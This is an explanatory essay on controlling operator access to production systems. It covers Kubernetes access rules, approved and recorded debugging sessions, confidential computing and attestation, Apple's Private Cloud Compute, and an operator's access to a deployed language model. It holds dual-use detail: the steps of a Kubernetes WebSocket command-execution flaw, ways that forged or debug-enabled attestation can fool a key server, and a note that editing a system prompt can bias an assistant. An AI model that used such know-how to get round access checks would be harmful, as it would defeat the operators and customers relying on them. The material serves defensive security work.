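RFC 8341 (2018) defines access control for NETCONF, a newer protocol for configuring network devices, as an ordered list of rules. Each rule permits or denies a group of users certain actions, such as reading or updating, on some part of the device's data. The device applies the first rule that matches a request. Suppose the first rule permits technicians to read everything, and the second denies them access to the branch that holds encryption keys. Technicians can still read the keys because the first rule matches all their read requests, so the administrator has to put the denial first.

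If no rule matches, NETCONF permits reading and refuses changes by default, except for data that the designers of the data format have marked as sensitive. This default is based on the assumption that most reading is harmless, which is reasonable for traffic counters but leaves a password readable if the designers did not mark its field.

Rules like these depend on every request specifying a value by name. A debugger reads memory by address, and nothing at an address indicates whether the bytes there are a packet count or a private key. Developers who want this kind of control have to build an interface that returns only chosen values, without giving access to the rest of memory.

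### Whether read-only access is safe

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on many machines, which it calls nodes. The programs run in containers, isolated environments that hold a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes manages containers in small groups called pods. On each node, an agent called the kubelet starts the containers and answers requests about them over the network. Some requests return health reports or measurements, while others run a command inside a container, which can expose the program's files and credentials.

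By default, the kubelet allows all requests, including anonymous ones. To restrict access, an operator has to configure it to check requests with the API server, the central program that controls the group of machines. The API server allows or denies each request based on roles. A role lists resources and the verbs allowed on each, such as "get" for reading and "create" for making something new or running a command.

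For years a single resource, nodes/proxy, covered most of what the kubelet could do. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024), the design document for finer-grained permissions, a monitoring tool that only needed to list pods had to hold the same permission as someone running commands. Operators commonly granted such tools only the "get" verb, believing this made the access read-only.

In January 2026 a security researcher published a way to run commands with that permission alone. Kubernetes (2026), in its announcement of the finer permissions, confirms the finding and its cause. The attack uses WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so that both sides can send data at any time:

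1. The attacker, holding the monitoring tool's access token, opens a WebSocket connection to the kubelet and names a container and a command. Every WebSocket connection has to begin with an HTTP GET request, the kind that browsers use to fetch pages.
2. The kubelet translates GET into the verb "get". Running commands has no resource of its own, so the kubelet files the request under nodes/proxy.
3. It asks the API server whether this account may "get" nodes/proxy, and the API server answers yes.
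4. The kubelet runs the command without checking for "create".

In the announcement's example, the command runs as the container's root user. Because the attacker connects directly to the kubelet, the API server's audit log records the permission check but not the command. According to the announcement, dozens of widely used installation packages grant the permission by default.

The project's security team received the report in November 2025 and closed it as intended behaviour. The team argued that requiring both "get" and "create" would mean adding special checks to two separate components, which would be brittle and might still miss cases. It preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so they would no longer need nodes/proxy. The researcher replied that Kubernetes had already added such a second check in version 1.35, when the same confusion between verbs affected commands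 sent through the API server. That precedent considerably weakens the claim that a second check is impractical, though it covered only one of the two components.

Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* documentation now warns that "get" on nodes/proxy "is not a read-only permission". Kubernetes strengthened its warnings on 28 January, two days after the researcher published.

Kubernetes made the narrower permissions permanent in version 1.36, in April 2026. They cover the list of pods, health checks and the kubelet's configuration. For a monitoring tool that only needs the list of pods, the old role grants "get" on nodes/proxy, and the new one grants "get" on nodes/pods. The kubelet in version 1.36 treats the two roles as follows.

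| Request to the kubelet | What the kubelet checks | Old role | New role |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the pods | "get" on nodes/pods, then on nodes/proxy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the kubelet's configuration | "get" on nodes/configz, then on nodes/proxy | Allowed | Refused |
| Run a command, by ordinary POST request | "create" on nodes/proxy | Refused | Refused |
| Run a command, by WebSocket | "get" on nodes/proxy | Allowed | Refused |

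The announcement gives a different example, a tool that reads measurements, and says the tool previously needed nodes/proxy. This appears to be wrong for tools that contact the kubelet directly, because the design document shows that a separate permission for measurements already existed. Some operators may therefore have been granting nodes/proxy to tools that never needed it.

Permission to run commands still falls under nodes/proxy. According to the Kubernetes design document, separate permissions for each way of running a command would be pointless, because someone who can already use one way gains nothing from a second. This is a good reason to keep those operations together, but it doesn't explain why "get" should be enough for any of them.

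Upgrading does not remove the danger either, because the kubelet still accepts nodes/proxy if the narrower check fails. This keeps existing tools working, but it leaves the old role in the table as dangerous in version 1.36 as it was before. An operator has to find and replace each such role. Tools that list pods on machines whose kubelet lacks the new checks will need the old permission until she upgrades those machines. The Kubernetes project expects that it may eventually withdraw nodes/proxy for monitoring, but has set no date.

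A permission that really is read-only can still expose secrets. The kubelet's list of pods includes each container's settings, so a tool with only nodes/pods can read any password a developer has typed directly into them. Before granting read access, an operator can use a test account with the same role to check everything the role can read, which would reveal the password. The operator can also use that account to try to run a command over each protocol the system accepts, which would have revealed the flaw in nodes/proxy.

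## How operator sessions are approved, recorded and ended

Under permission rules like those in Kubernetes, an engineer whose account can run commands in a container can do so at any time, even when nothing is wrong, and so can anyone who steals her credentials. Just-in-time access replaces this standing permission with a temporary one that an operator requests when she needs it. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, describes the company's version, called access on demand. An engineer who is eligible for a role gets its permissions only after a colleague approves a temporary grant, which typically lasts less than a day.

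### One session from request to review

Suppose a company's payroll program freezes the night before payday, and Dana, the on-call engineer, needs to inspect it. The company is fictional, but its controls follow ones that Google and Oracle describe.

Dana's request must give a reason and the number of an open incident. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends this because software can check an incident number much more easily than free text. For example, a Google support worker who looks at payment details can link the access to a customer's case, and a program can check that the details belong to that customer. The request also leaves a record of why Dana connected, but that record is of little use if the software accepts any number in the right format, or if an intruder using Dana's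 account can open an incident. For its more sensitive services, Google requires the reason to refer to an ongoing emergency.

Dana's colleague Omar then has to approve the request. His approval adds his name, the time and the scope of his consent to the record. Barrett and colleagues point out that an approver can be much more confident about one specific command than about broad access. If Omar lets Dana "debug the payroll program", he also lets her read every salary and key in its memory. He may also agree only because Dana is senior to him or is standing at his desk. Barrett and colleagues consider the system of little value if people cannot say no, and they suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards or having someone else audit a share of approvals.

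Once Omar agrees, Dana receives a short-lived credential. Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (2026) describes this process for database machines that Oracle runs for customers. The machines normally have no accounts that Oracle's staff can log in to. An approval creates an account for each named person, tied to a key on a hardware device, and opens a network route to the approved machines. Administrators can therefore list everyone who had access at a given time. A short-lived credential can still grant broad access. On Google's production system, a member of a role can read, change or delete all the data the role owns and run code with its authority.

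Dana connects through a recording proxy, a machine that passes on her commands and keeps a log of them. Google describes one in the same book, called Tool Proxy, which handles a command as follows:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs the request.
2. The proxy checks whether a written policy allows her group to run that command.
3. If the policy marks the command as sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second named group.
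4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output.

The servers refuse administrative commands that arrive any other way, except in emergencies. Google's policies can also let harmless commands, such as one that lists resource use, run without approval.

This produces a good record of a command that stops a program. Debugger use is harder to record, because a single command opens a session in which Dana can read any memory address. According to Barrett and colleagues, a reviewer can learn little about what the engineer did from a log entry for opening such a session, and a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording tools. A full transcript helps, but reviewers may have to replay parts of it to understand them. The transcript also contains any password that appeared on the screen, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the payroll program. Google Cloud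 acknowledges that detecting misuse from logged commands is "vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation".

The proxy is an attractive target for attackers because it can reach every server behind it. Google says that its proxies pass on each engineer's identity and do not run requests under their own role. That avoids the fault in Visual Studio's monitor, which ran with its owner's permissions no matter who connected. In the Tool Proxy example, however, the servers accept administrative actions only from the proxy's role, so an intruder who controlled the proxy could presumably send commands without approval.

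When Dana finishes or her time runs out, the system ends her access. Oracle's system deletes the temporary account and its files, and stops every process the account started. This would not undo a change Dana made inside the payroll program, for example with Python's remote debugging feature, because that program runs under another account. Changes to the program's files would remain even after a restart.

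Someone then reviews the session. Google leaves reviews of emergency access mostly to the engineer's own team, because teammates can tell when a colleague has opened something she didn't need. A central security team looks for outside intruders, who may move between teams and do only one or two odd things in each. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps. Reviews also require that the logs still exist and that the people they describe can't edit them.

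### How much a second approver helps

Two-person approval, which some AI companies also use for access to model weights, protects against a single stolen account or dishonest engineer. Suppose 100 engineers can open sessions, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. If any engineer can act alone, the chance that an intruder gets in is the chance that at least one engineer is compromised, which is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

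With two-person approval, the intruder must compromise two engineers. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9.1 per cent. Subtracting this from the first figure, before rounding, gives a chance of about 0.5 per cent that two or more are compromised. The second approver cuts the risk by a factor of about 20. The reduction would be larger if both compromises had to happen in the same week and one of the two engineers had to be an authorized approver.

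Engineers at one company usually work on similar, centrally managed computers, and Barrett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several or all of them. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw that gives access to every workstation, the chance that two or more engineers are compromised rises to about 1.5 per cent, three times the earlier figure. Requiring a third approver would hardly lower it.

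Google makes engineers confirm risky operations on a phone with stricter security settings, a process it calls three-factor authorization. An attacker would then have to break into two different kinds of device. Google had found that giving people a second, more secure workstation was expensive and difficult to maintain. Phone confirmation doesn't stop a dishonest engineer, because the person who makes the request also confirms it. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

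The calculation also assumes that one engineer's dishonesty is independent of another's. In practice, one can recruit the other, or two friends can approve each other's requests for years. A company can make this harder by having software choose the approver, though a team of four has few people to choose from.

Approving requests without checking them does similar damage, even when the approver is honest. If Omar approves whatever arrives, an intruder needs only Dana's account. If approvers accept three in ten false requests, an intruder who makes one attempt succeeds in about 2.9 per cent of years (30 per cent of 9.5 per cent), nearly six times the original 0.5 per cent. An intruder who can try another approver after a refusal will succeed more often. Letting harmless commands through without approval may help, because approvers then have fewer requests to read.

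### Copies that outlive the session

Dana might save a memory dump of the payroll program and copy it to her workstation to study in the morning. Her account on the server expires that night, but the dump may still hold salaries and the database password, and anyone who gets into the workstation can read it. The approval, the proxy and the expiry cover only the server, so the company needs separate rules for where staff may store the file, who may open it and when they must delete it.

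Microsoft described such a failure in 2023 and later corrected its account. A China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group reached email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and 503 related personal accounts.

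Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) set out how the key had probably escaped:

1. In April 2021 a system that signed consumer logins crashed and saved a memory dump. Software should have kept the key out of the dump, but a timing fault let it in.
2. The dump, which Microsoft believed at the time to contain no keys, went from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Scans for credentials missed the key.
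3. The group later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft's production network had dedicated accounts, secure workstations, hardware login tokens and just-in-time access. According to this version of events, these controls no longer protected the file once it had left that network.

Microsoft said from the start that it had not kept logs long enough to have a record of the theft, and called this route the most probable one. On 12 March 2024 it added a correction saying that "we have not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material". It also withdrew its description of the timing fault, which had affected whether a dump could leave the signing system, not whether the dump could contain the key. Moving the dump had not been prohibited in 2021. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that the key left through operational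 errors and that the group found it in a debugging environment.

But the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that Microsoft had only theorized that such a leak was technically possible. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses and still did not know how the group got the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that its account was inaccurate, but it did not correct it publicly until March 2024.

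The case is therefore poor evidence that a crash dump leaked the key. The passwords in TeleMessage's heap dumps are much better evidence that dumps can be dangerous. But Microsoft's missing logs matter for any later review. The supposed leak began in 2021 and the State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023, so logs kept for only a year could not have shown whether the leak happened.

Microsoft now prohibits staff from taking such dumps out of production. It also improved its scans for credentials, but in 2024 it reported finding limitations in the scanning technology. A company that copies a dump elsewhere should therefore assume the dump contains every secret the program held, even if a scan finds none.

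### When the customer has to approve

Omar's approval may not reassure the company's customers, since he and Dana have the same employer. Some cloud providers let the customer approve access as well, as Microsoft does for Azure with Customer Lockbox. An engineer who cannot solve a problem with standard tools requests temporary access, and software checks the scope of the request and how the engineer logged in. A Microsoft manager may also have to approve the request. If the work needs direct access to customer data, the customer is notified, can read the related support ticket, and approves or refuses the request.

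Microsoft has a separate version for email, documents and other Microsoft 365 services, in which a support manager always has to approve access before the customer does. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes an equivalent service that cryptographically signs each approval request and lets customers revoke access they have already approved.

| Service | Unanswered request lapses after | Access lasts | Main cases outside the customer's approval |
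|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Lockbox for Azure | 4 days | The time stated in the request | Emergencies, accidental exposure, legal demands |
| Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365 | 12 hours | At most 4 hours | Legal demands |
| Google Access Approval | 14 days | Until it expires or the customer revokes it | Urgent outages, except for workloads under two of Google's data-control packages |

The accidental exposure in the first row can happen during ordinary debugging. In Microsoft's example, a network engineer captures traffic on a device to find a fault and sees customer data in it. The customer gets no request, because the engineer was not trying to read the data. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, considers Lockbox useful for sensitive data but notes that Microsoft can bypass it for emergency or legal reasons.

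Just-in-time access, where the customer's staff activate a role only when they need it, can interfere with approval. On Azure, an approver must already hold the right role when Lockbox starts to process a request, so someone who activates it after the notice arrives cannot approve the request.

Providers also give customers different amounts of evidence. In Microsoft 365, the audit log lists each action an engineer took but identifies the engineer only as "Microsoft Operator". Oracle sends the customer a separate record of each person's commands and keystrokes, and lets the customer end the session. Customers can check that Microsoft follows the process by comparing the emails they received with the request history, but both come from Microsoft and could match even if an engineer had got in by another route. Microsoft also points to an outside auditor's report, which is more independent but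 covers the process in general, not a particular customer's data. Some systems avoid this problem by not allowing operator sessions.

Google customers can also keep the encryption keys for their stored data outside Google. According to Google Cloud, its staff then cannot decrypt that data without the customer's approval. This protects less against a debugger, because a running program has already decrypted the data it is using.

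### Approvals during an outage

Engineers object that approvals slow repairs when a service is down. A fault that appears at 2 a.m. can last five hours longer than necessary if the customer's only approver is asleep until 7 a.m. The providers' own terms support the objection. Google Cloud warns that support response times "may be dramatically increased" under Access Approval, and its service guarantees exclude disruption to the extent that the feature contributed to it. It advises against the feature for projects that need high availability and fast support. An earlier edition of Oracle's *Operator Access Control* required customers to monitor and answer access requests around the clock.

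The usual solution is an emergency override, often called breakglass access, which lets an engineer bypass the normal checks but leaves a record. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use closely and testing it regularly. If the override has to work when the normal network checks fail, they recommend allowing it only from specific rooms with extra physical security. They also treat frequent use as a sign that engineers lack a safer tool for some task.

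By 2024, Google had narrowed its own override so that even emergency access to its most critical services needed a colleague's approval. The one exception was for when Google's staff are locked out of their own systems. The login keys for that case are stored offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session.

Google's engineers can still access customer data without the customer's approval during an outage. They have to give a reason, and supported services show the customer a log of the access. This exception largely answers the complaint about delay, but the customer learns of the access too late to refuse it. If an engineer saw a password or key during the outage, the customer may need to replace it.

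Tighter access can also prevent some outages, because engineers cause some by mistyping commands. Google estimated that its Zero Touch Prod programme could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. The programme requires every change to production to be made by automation, checked by software first, or made through an audited override. According to slides published by USENIX (2019), Google's engineers classified a sample of outage reports and extended the result to all the outages in scope. They also said that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the programme.

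The estimate is Google's own and is now seven years old. It covers automation and software checks as well as approvals, so the contribution of a second person's approval cannot be separated out. It also does not appear to subtract the time engineers lost waiting for approval in other outages. In its 2024 account, Google Cloud calls temporary grants "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles, but gives no count. Other companies may rely more on manual access. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a 2024 conference talk, described daily manual work in production as common even at companies with strong security programmes. Such a company would have to automate that work before requiring approvals, or its engineers would need approval many times a day.

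## Removing debug access and proving that it is gone

A company with an approval system can still open a debugging session whenever it chooses, and so can an intruder who gets past the approvals. Some providers instead build machines on which nobody can open one. These providers have to block debug access through hardware as well as software, and customers who cannot inspect the data centre need evidence that the provider has done so.

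### Locking the debug port on a chip

Most processors have a hardware debug port, a set of electrical contacts through which an engineer can stop the processor and read or change its registers and memory. The most common standard is JTAG. Factories use the port to test new chips, and developers use it to find faults that occur before an operating system starts. Using the port normally requires physical access, but an operator can use it remotely if it is connected to a networked machine.

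A manufacturer can lock the port permanently by blowing a fuse, a tiny part of the chip that can change state only once. The chip checks the fuse when it powers up and keeps the port closed. The manufacturer then cannot use the port to examine a faulty device that a customer sends back. A signed challenge keeps that option open:

1. The engineer connects a debugger, and the chip sends its serial number and a random number.
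2. She passes both to the manufacturer's signing server, which checks that she may debug that device and signs the two numbers with a private key.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the factory stored in it, and opens the port.

The signature works on only one chip, and only once, because the chip sends a new random number each time. But anyone who steals the signing key can unlock every chip that trusts it. Some devices use a password instead, which gives little protection if they all have the same one.

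The lock also has to work from the moment the chip starts. MITRE's *CWE-1244*, an entry in a catalogue of common design weaknesses, describes a chip that locks its debug port by setting a bit in a register, but only after its built-in startup code has handed control to the user's software. Anyone connected to the port before then can change how the device boots, then read everything in the processor, including its encryption keys. The fix is to have the bit set to "locked" at power-up. F-Secure Labs found a fault of this kind in ClickShare, a wireless presentation system made by Barco. The fault let a user bypass secure boot, the check that a device starts only approved software.

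Some designers deliberately allow full debugging early in boot, so that an authorized engineer cannot see data from the previous session. This is reasonable if the chip can already check who is connecting. Designers can also get the check wrong. In another of MITRE's examples, a processor tests both the privilege level of a debug request and a password, but grants access if either test succeeds.

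### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation is meant to let a distant customer verify that a debug port is locked. Suppose the payroll company moves its program to a rented cloud machine and wants to release the database key only if the cloud provider's staff cannot read the program's memory. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host, the software that runs the physical machine.

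1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine loads, the hardware computes a hash of its software, a short value that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. **Request.** The company's key server sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a public and a private key, then asks the hardware for a statement that contains the hash, the machine's settings, the random number and a digest of the public key.
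3. **Signature.** The hardware signs the statement with a private key that the host should not be able to read. Certificates from the manufacturer show that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor.
4. **Comparison.** The key server checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hash and settings with the values it expects.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the database key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

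The random number prevents the host from reusing an old statement. Including the public key prevents the host from presenting a genuine statement from one machine and receiving the database key on another.

The key server needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash. The company can compute the hash for software it built itself, but it may have to rely on the provider's published values for the provider's firmware. The company can also have a separate verification service do the comparison. Google's Confidential Space, which the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) assessed, can use such a service from Intel. Google then does not have to verify its own machines, although Intel also makes the processors that sign the statements.

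### Why a client has to check the debug setting

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are the two main technologies for confidential virtual machines on server processors. Both have a debugging option that lets developers find faults in software the host could not otherwise inspect. The host sets this option when it starts the virtual machine and cannot change it afterwards. NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs, which run most large AI models, have a developer mode for the same purpose.

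| Technology | Where a client finds the setting | What happens when debugging is on |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The DEBUG bit in the virtual machine's attributes | The host can read and change the virtual machine's memory and processor state |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The DEBUG bit in the guest policy | The host can have the virtual machine's memory decrypted |
| NVIDIA GPUs | The debug status in the GPU's attestation result | The GPU turns off its security protections so that debugging and profiling tools work |

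Suppose a dishonest employee of the cloud provider starts a second copy of the payroll machine with debugging on. The copy's hash matches the original's because the software is identical and both Intel and AMD record the debug setting in a separate field. The signature is also genuine. If the key server checks only the signature and the hash, it will send the database key to a machine whose memory the employee can read. The hardware reports the debug setting accurately but does not force the key server to check it, so the key server has to reject every statement that shows debugging on.

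NVIDIA's developer mode follows the same steps as its protected mode, so engineers can use it to check that a program works and measure its speed. It does not keep data confidential, so it should never handle real data. An inference server keeps a model's weights and activations mostly in GPU memory, so a client that uses a GPU has to check the GPU's statement as well as the processor's. Engineers can still use the debug modes on test machines, with made-up data and separate keys.

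### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its servers, which Apple calls nodes, have to decrypt a user's request to run a model on it. Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, promises that staff with administrative access cannot read the request, even while they are working to fix an outage.

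PCC nodes have no remote shell or interactive debugger. They also lack the tools that debugging requires, and they cannot enable the developer mode found on other Apple devices. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and it cannot create new executable code while running. An operator therefore cannot add a debugger later, as an engineer could on an ordinary server.

Apple also removed the general-purpose logging system. Only logs and metrics with fields that Apple specified and audited beforehand can leave a node. This should prevent the common accident in which a troubleshooting log captures thousands of user requests, provided the reviewers notice any field that could carry user data.

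The user's device enforces these restrictions by refusing to send data to a node that does not meet them:

1. The device asks for nodes, and a load balancer suggests a few that are likely to be free. The load balancer does not know who the user is, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
2. The device checks each node's certificate and compares its measurements with a public log of PCC software releases.
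3. It encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass both checks can read it. The load balancer and other equipment along the way cannot.
4. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. At every restart it also replaces the encryption key for its data storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

An intruder who took over one node could read only a small share of requests and could not easily route a particular person's requests to that node.

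The software log is append-only, so Apple cannot remove a release from it without detection. Apple would have to list a release containing a debugger before any device would send data to that release. Researchers could then look for the debugger in the published software images. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish its images, or until a relevant update is available, whichever comes first. A bad release could therefore be in use before outsiders could examine it. The log would still hold lasting evidence of the release, which should deter Apple from trying.

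Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes an environment in which researchers can run PCC's node software in a virtual machine on their own Macs. The main programs are identical to those on a real node, but Apple adapted the startup process and kernel. Researchers can modify the software, attach a debugger and send requests to demonstration models. No user data is at risk, because users' devices send requests only to nodes with a valid certificate, which a researcher's Mac presumably cannot obtain. Apple also released source code for several components, including the one that filters logs, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

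Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the security company's researchers has since used this environment to find a significant flaw in the program that prepares a node at startup. The flaw let an attacker write files with full administrative authority. The researcher used it to redirect a node's telemetry, the stream of data about its operation, to a server he controlled, which defeated the restriction on what may leave a node. Apple paid $150,000, which equals its maximum for exposing request data or other sensitive user information from a privileged position on the network.

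MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) confirms that an attacker in such a position might have obtained sensitive information, and that Apple fixed the flaw. The record scores the flaw as having no effect on the system's integrity, which seems too lenient if an attacker could write files as an administrator. On 18 May 2026, CISA listed no known exploitation.

The flaw was in software that Apple had released for PCC, so a node running that release could still match the public log. Attestation lets a device identify the software on a node, but people still have to find the faults in that software. Opening the software to researchers evidently helped here.

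### Moving PCC to Google's data centres

PCC ran only on Apple's own hardware until June 2026, when Apple began extending it to Google Cloud for more demanding work, including complex reasoning and models that use software tools. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the requirements remain the same, including the ban on privileged access to running nodes. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices still reject any release that Apple has not approved.

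Apple's own nodes depend on Apple's chips for their security, while the new ones use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, and Titan, a Google security chip that checks what a server boots. To keep the host out, Apple relies on the processor and also requires the host's software to meet the same rules on transparency and privileged access as the software inside the virtual machine. Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software to make this possible (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

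Apple also keeps the keys that attestation covers in a separate confidential virtual machine, closed to outside inputs. A public-style ledger, which Apple describes as append-only and cryptographically verifiable, lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), a report on a talk by Apple's security chief Ivan Krstić, explains that Apple takes these precautions because it considers confidential computing insufficient unless combined with measures such as public software and supply-chain checks.

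The extension did not have all these protections when it began. Apple said it would move gradually towards the full set during a preview over the summer of 2026, but did not specify in its announcement which ones would come late. It promised researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, with details of the programme to follow later in the year. Outsiders therefore had less to examine at the start than they had for PCC on Apple's hardware.

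### Amazon's claim and who checked it

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes a similar promise about Nitro, the hardware and software beneath its rented virtual machines. AWS states that nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. Staff who maintain a host must use a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The system authenticates, authorizes and logs each command.

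AWS hired NCC Group to review these claims in late 2022. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) lists seven claims that NCC Group examined, including that employees cannot log in to a host or put their own code on it. NCC Group found "no gaps" in the design that would compromise the claims. Liguori is an AWS vice-president, but NCC Group published the report itself. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review of the Nitro design.

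A favourable design review by specialists is useful evidence, because a forgotten login route is the kind of thing they would look for, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular host is running today. An iPhone checks a PCC node before each request, whereas NCC Group's conclusion applies to the design it saw more than three years ago. AWS does offer attestation for Nitro Enclaves, which lets customers verify the software in these isolated environments inside their virtual machines.

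AWS has since extended the promise to AI models. In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, it claims that Mantle, the inference engine for its Bedrock AI service, gives operators no technical means of reaching customer data. A customer relying on that claim should ask whether an outsider has reviewed Mantle specifically, since a review of Nitro would not cover a fault in the inference engine.

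### Trusting the company that makes the hardware

Customers of all these systems must still trust whoever makes the hardware and holds its signing keys. A manufacturer could build a chip with a hidden debug port, or sign a false statement about a machine. In *PCC*, a review published days after the 2024 announcement, the security company Trail of Bits argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple also writes the phone software that checks the attestation.

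Apple replies that no single employee could easily cheat. It photographs each node's components at high resolution during manufacture and fits a tamper switch. When the node reaches the data centre, several teams check it again with an outside observer present before it receives a certificate. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this provisioning process. These checks protect well against a corrupt supplier or a few dishonest employees, but less well against a decision by Apple's leadership, because Apple designed the process and chose the auditor. Requiring hardware from two vendors, as the Google Cloud version does for some components, addresses this objection better because one dishonest vendor could not forge the whole statement.

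Trail of Bits, working only from Apple's announcement, praised the design overall but had other concerns. It doubted that Apple would release enough code for a proper review, a concern Apple partly addressed four months later by releasing source code and the research environment. It also warned that Apple's custom GPUs might leak data. Trail of Bits had found a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which could let one program on a shared GPU recover another's AI output, and Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable. It acknowledged that PCC's measures against targeting particular users might limit the damage, since an attacker would struggle to get onto the same node as a chosen victim.

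Its remaining concern was model quality. Users' requests can change over time until they no longer resemble the data a model learned from, and the model's answers get worse. Apple's engineers might not notice, because the restricted logs might not contain the information they need. The published log filter helps researchers check what can leave a node, but it doesn't give Apple's engineers more information about the requests.

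### Physical attacks on the processor

In late 2025, university researchers published three attacks that undermined confidential computing on machines they could physically reach. Battering RAM used a roughly $50 device to defeat protections on servers with Intel and AMD processors. WireTap extracted an attestation key from SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program. TEE.fail, which needed less than $1,000 of equipment, extended the results to newer servers that use TDX and SEV-SNP. It obtained Intel attestation keys, used them to forge statements that passed as genuine, and showed how this could undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

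Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement that a machine has debugging turned off, even if the machine has no protection at all. A client that checks the debug setting would still send its secrets to that machine.

Intel and AMD replied that these products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. This matches the products' stated limits, but customers often buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the machines. The attacks require time with the hardware and control of the host's software, so they matter much less if the intruder is remote. The payroll company could reasonably accept the risk if it trusts the data centre's guards but worries about stolen administrator passwords.

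Apple's designs take attackers with physical access into account. On Google Cloud, the hardware ledger could stop an attacker from using a key taken from a server bought elsewhere, if Apple's checks reject machines that are not on the ledger. The ledger would not help if the attacker had tampered with a listed machine. Apple's requirement for a second vendor's hardware might help in that case, depending on which components it covers.

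### Finding faults without a debugger

If the payroll program froze on a machine with no debug access, Dana could not attach a debugger to see what it was doing. She could check the metrics that someone had chosen in advance and try to reproduce the fault on a test machine with made-up salaries. That might not work if one employee's unusual record caused the fault. She could also write a new metric and release it through the normal process, but it might not be ready before payday.

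AWS acknowledges that, without debug access, its staff in rare cases cannot find a subtle fault on a production host and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. AWS considers this less convenient but better for customers, and says that it has to test its systems more thoroughly before release as a result.

Losing debug access matters less to a company that runs identical software on thousands of machines, because it can restart a faulty machine or move the work elsewhere and investigate later. Approved and recorded sessions may be more practical for a small team with a single server and software that changes every week, since it would find the loss harder to work around. Removing debug access also shuts out inspectors who need to examine a model's activations, unless the provider builds a separate interface for them and includes it in the software that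 clients agree to trust.

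## What reading or changing a running model's internals gives an operator

An operator with access to a deployed model can read or change its weights, activations, cache of earlier tokens and configuration. Each reveals different things, and a change to one may last for a single request or until somebody replaces a file. Suppose the payroll company adds a language model assistant that answers employees' questions about their pay, and Dana maintains its server.

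### Weights and configuration

If Dana copies the weights, she can use the model without the company's logs, usage limits or misuse checks. A company can replace a stolen password within minutes, but it can't disable copied weights, which is one reason AI companies restrict staff access to them. The weights don't contain the employees' questions, but they help a reader interpret the other kinds of state, because the known ways of recovering exact text from activations need a copy of the model to compare against.

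The configuration is mostly readable text. The system prompt may contain confidential instructions, and the settings may contain a password. Dana could make the assistant blame every late payment on the employee's bank by adding one line to the system prompt. The change would affect every user until someone restored the old text.

### Recovering a user's text from activations

As a language model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Some systems run a model's first layers on the user's device and send only hidden states to a server, on the assumption that nobody can turn them back into words.

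Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that this assumption is wrong. They prove that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. A mapping with this property is called injective. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The model consists of smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, so this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.
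2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere", and the researchers construct one.
3. Training starts from random weights, so the model starts outside that set.
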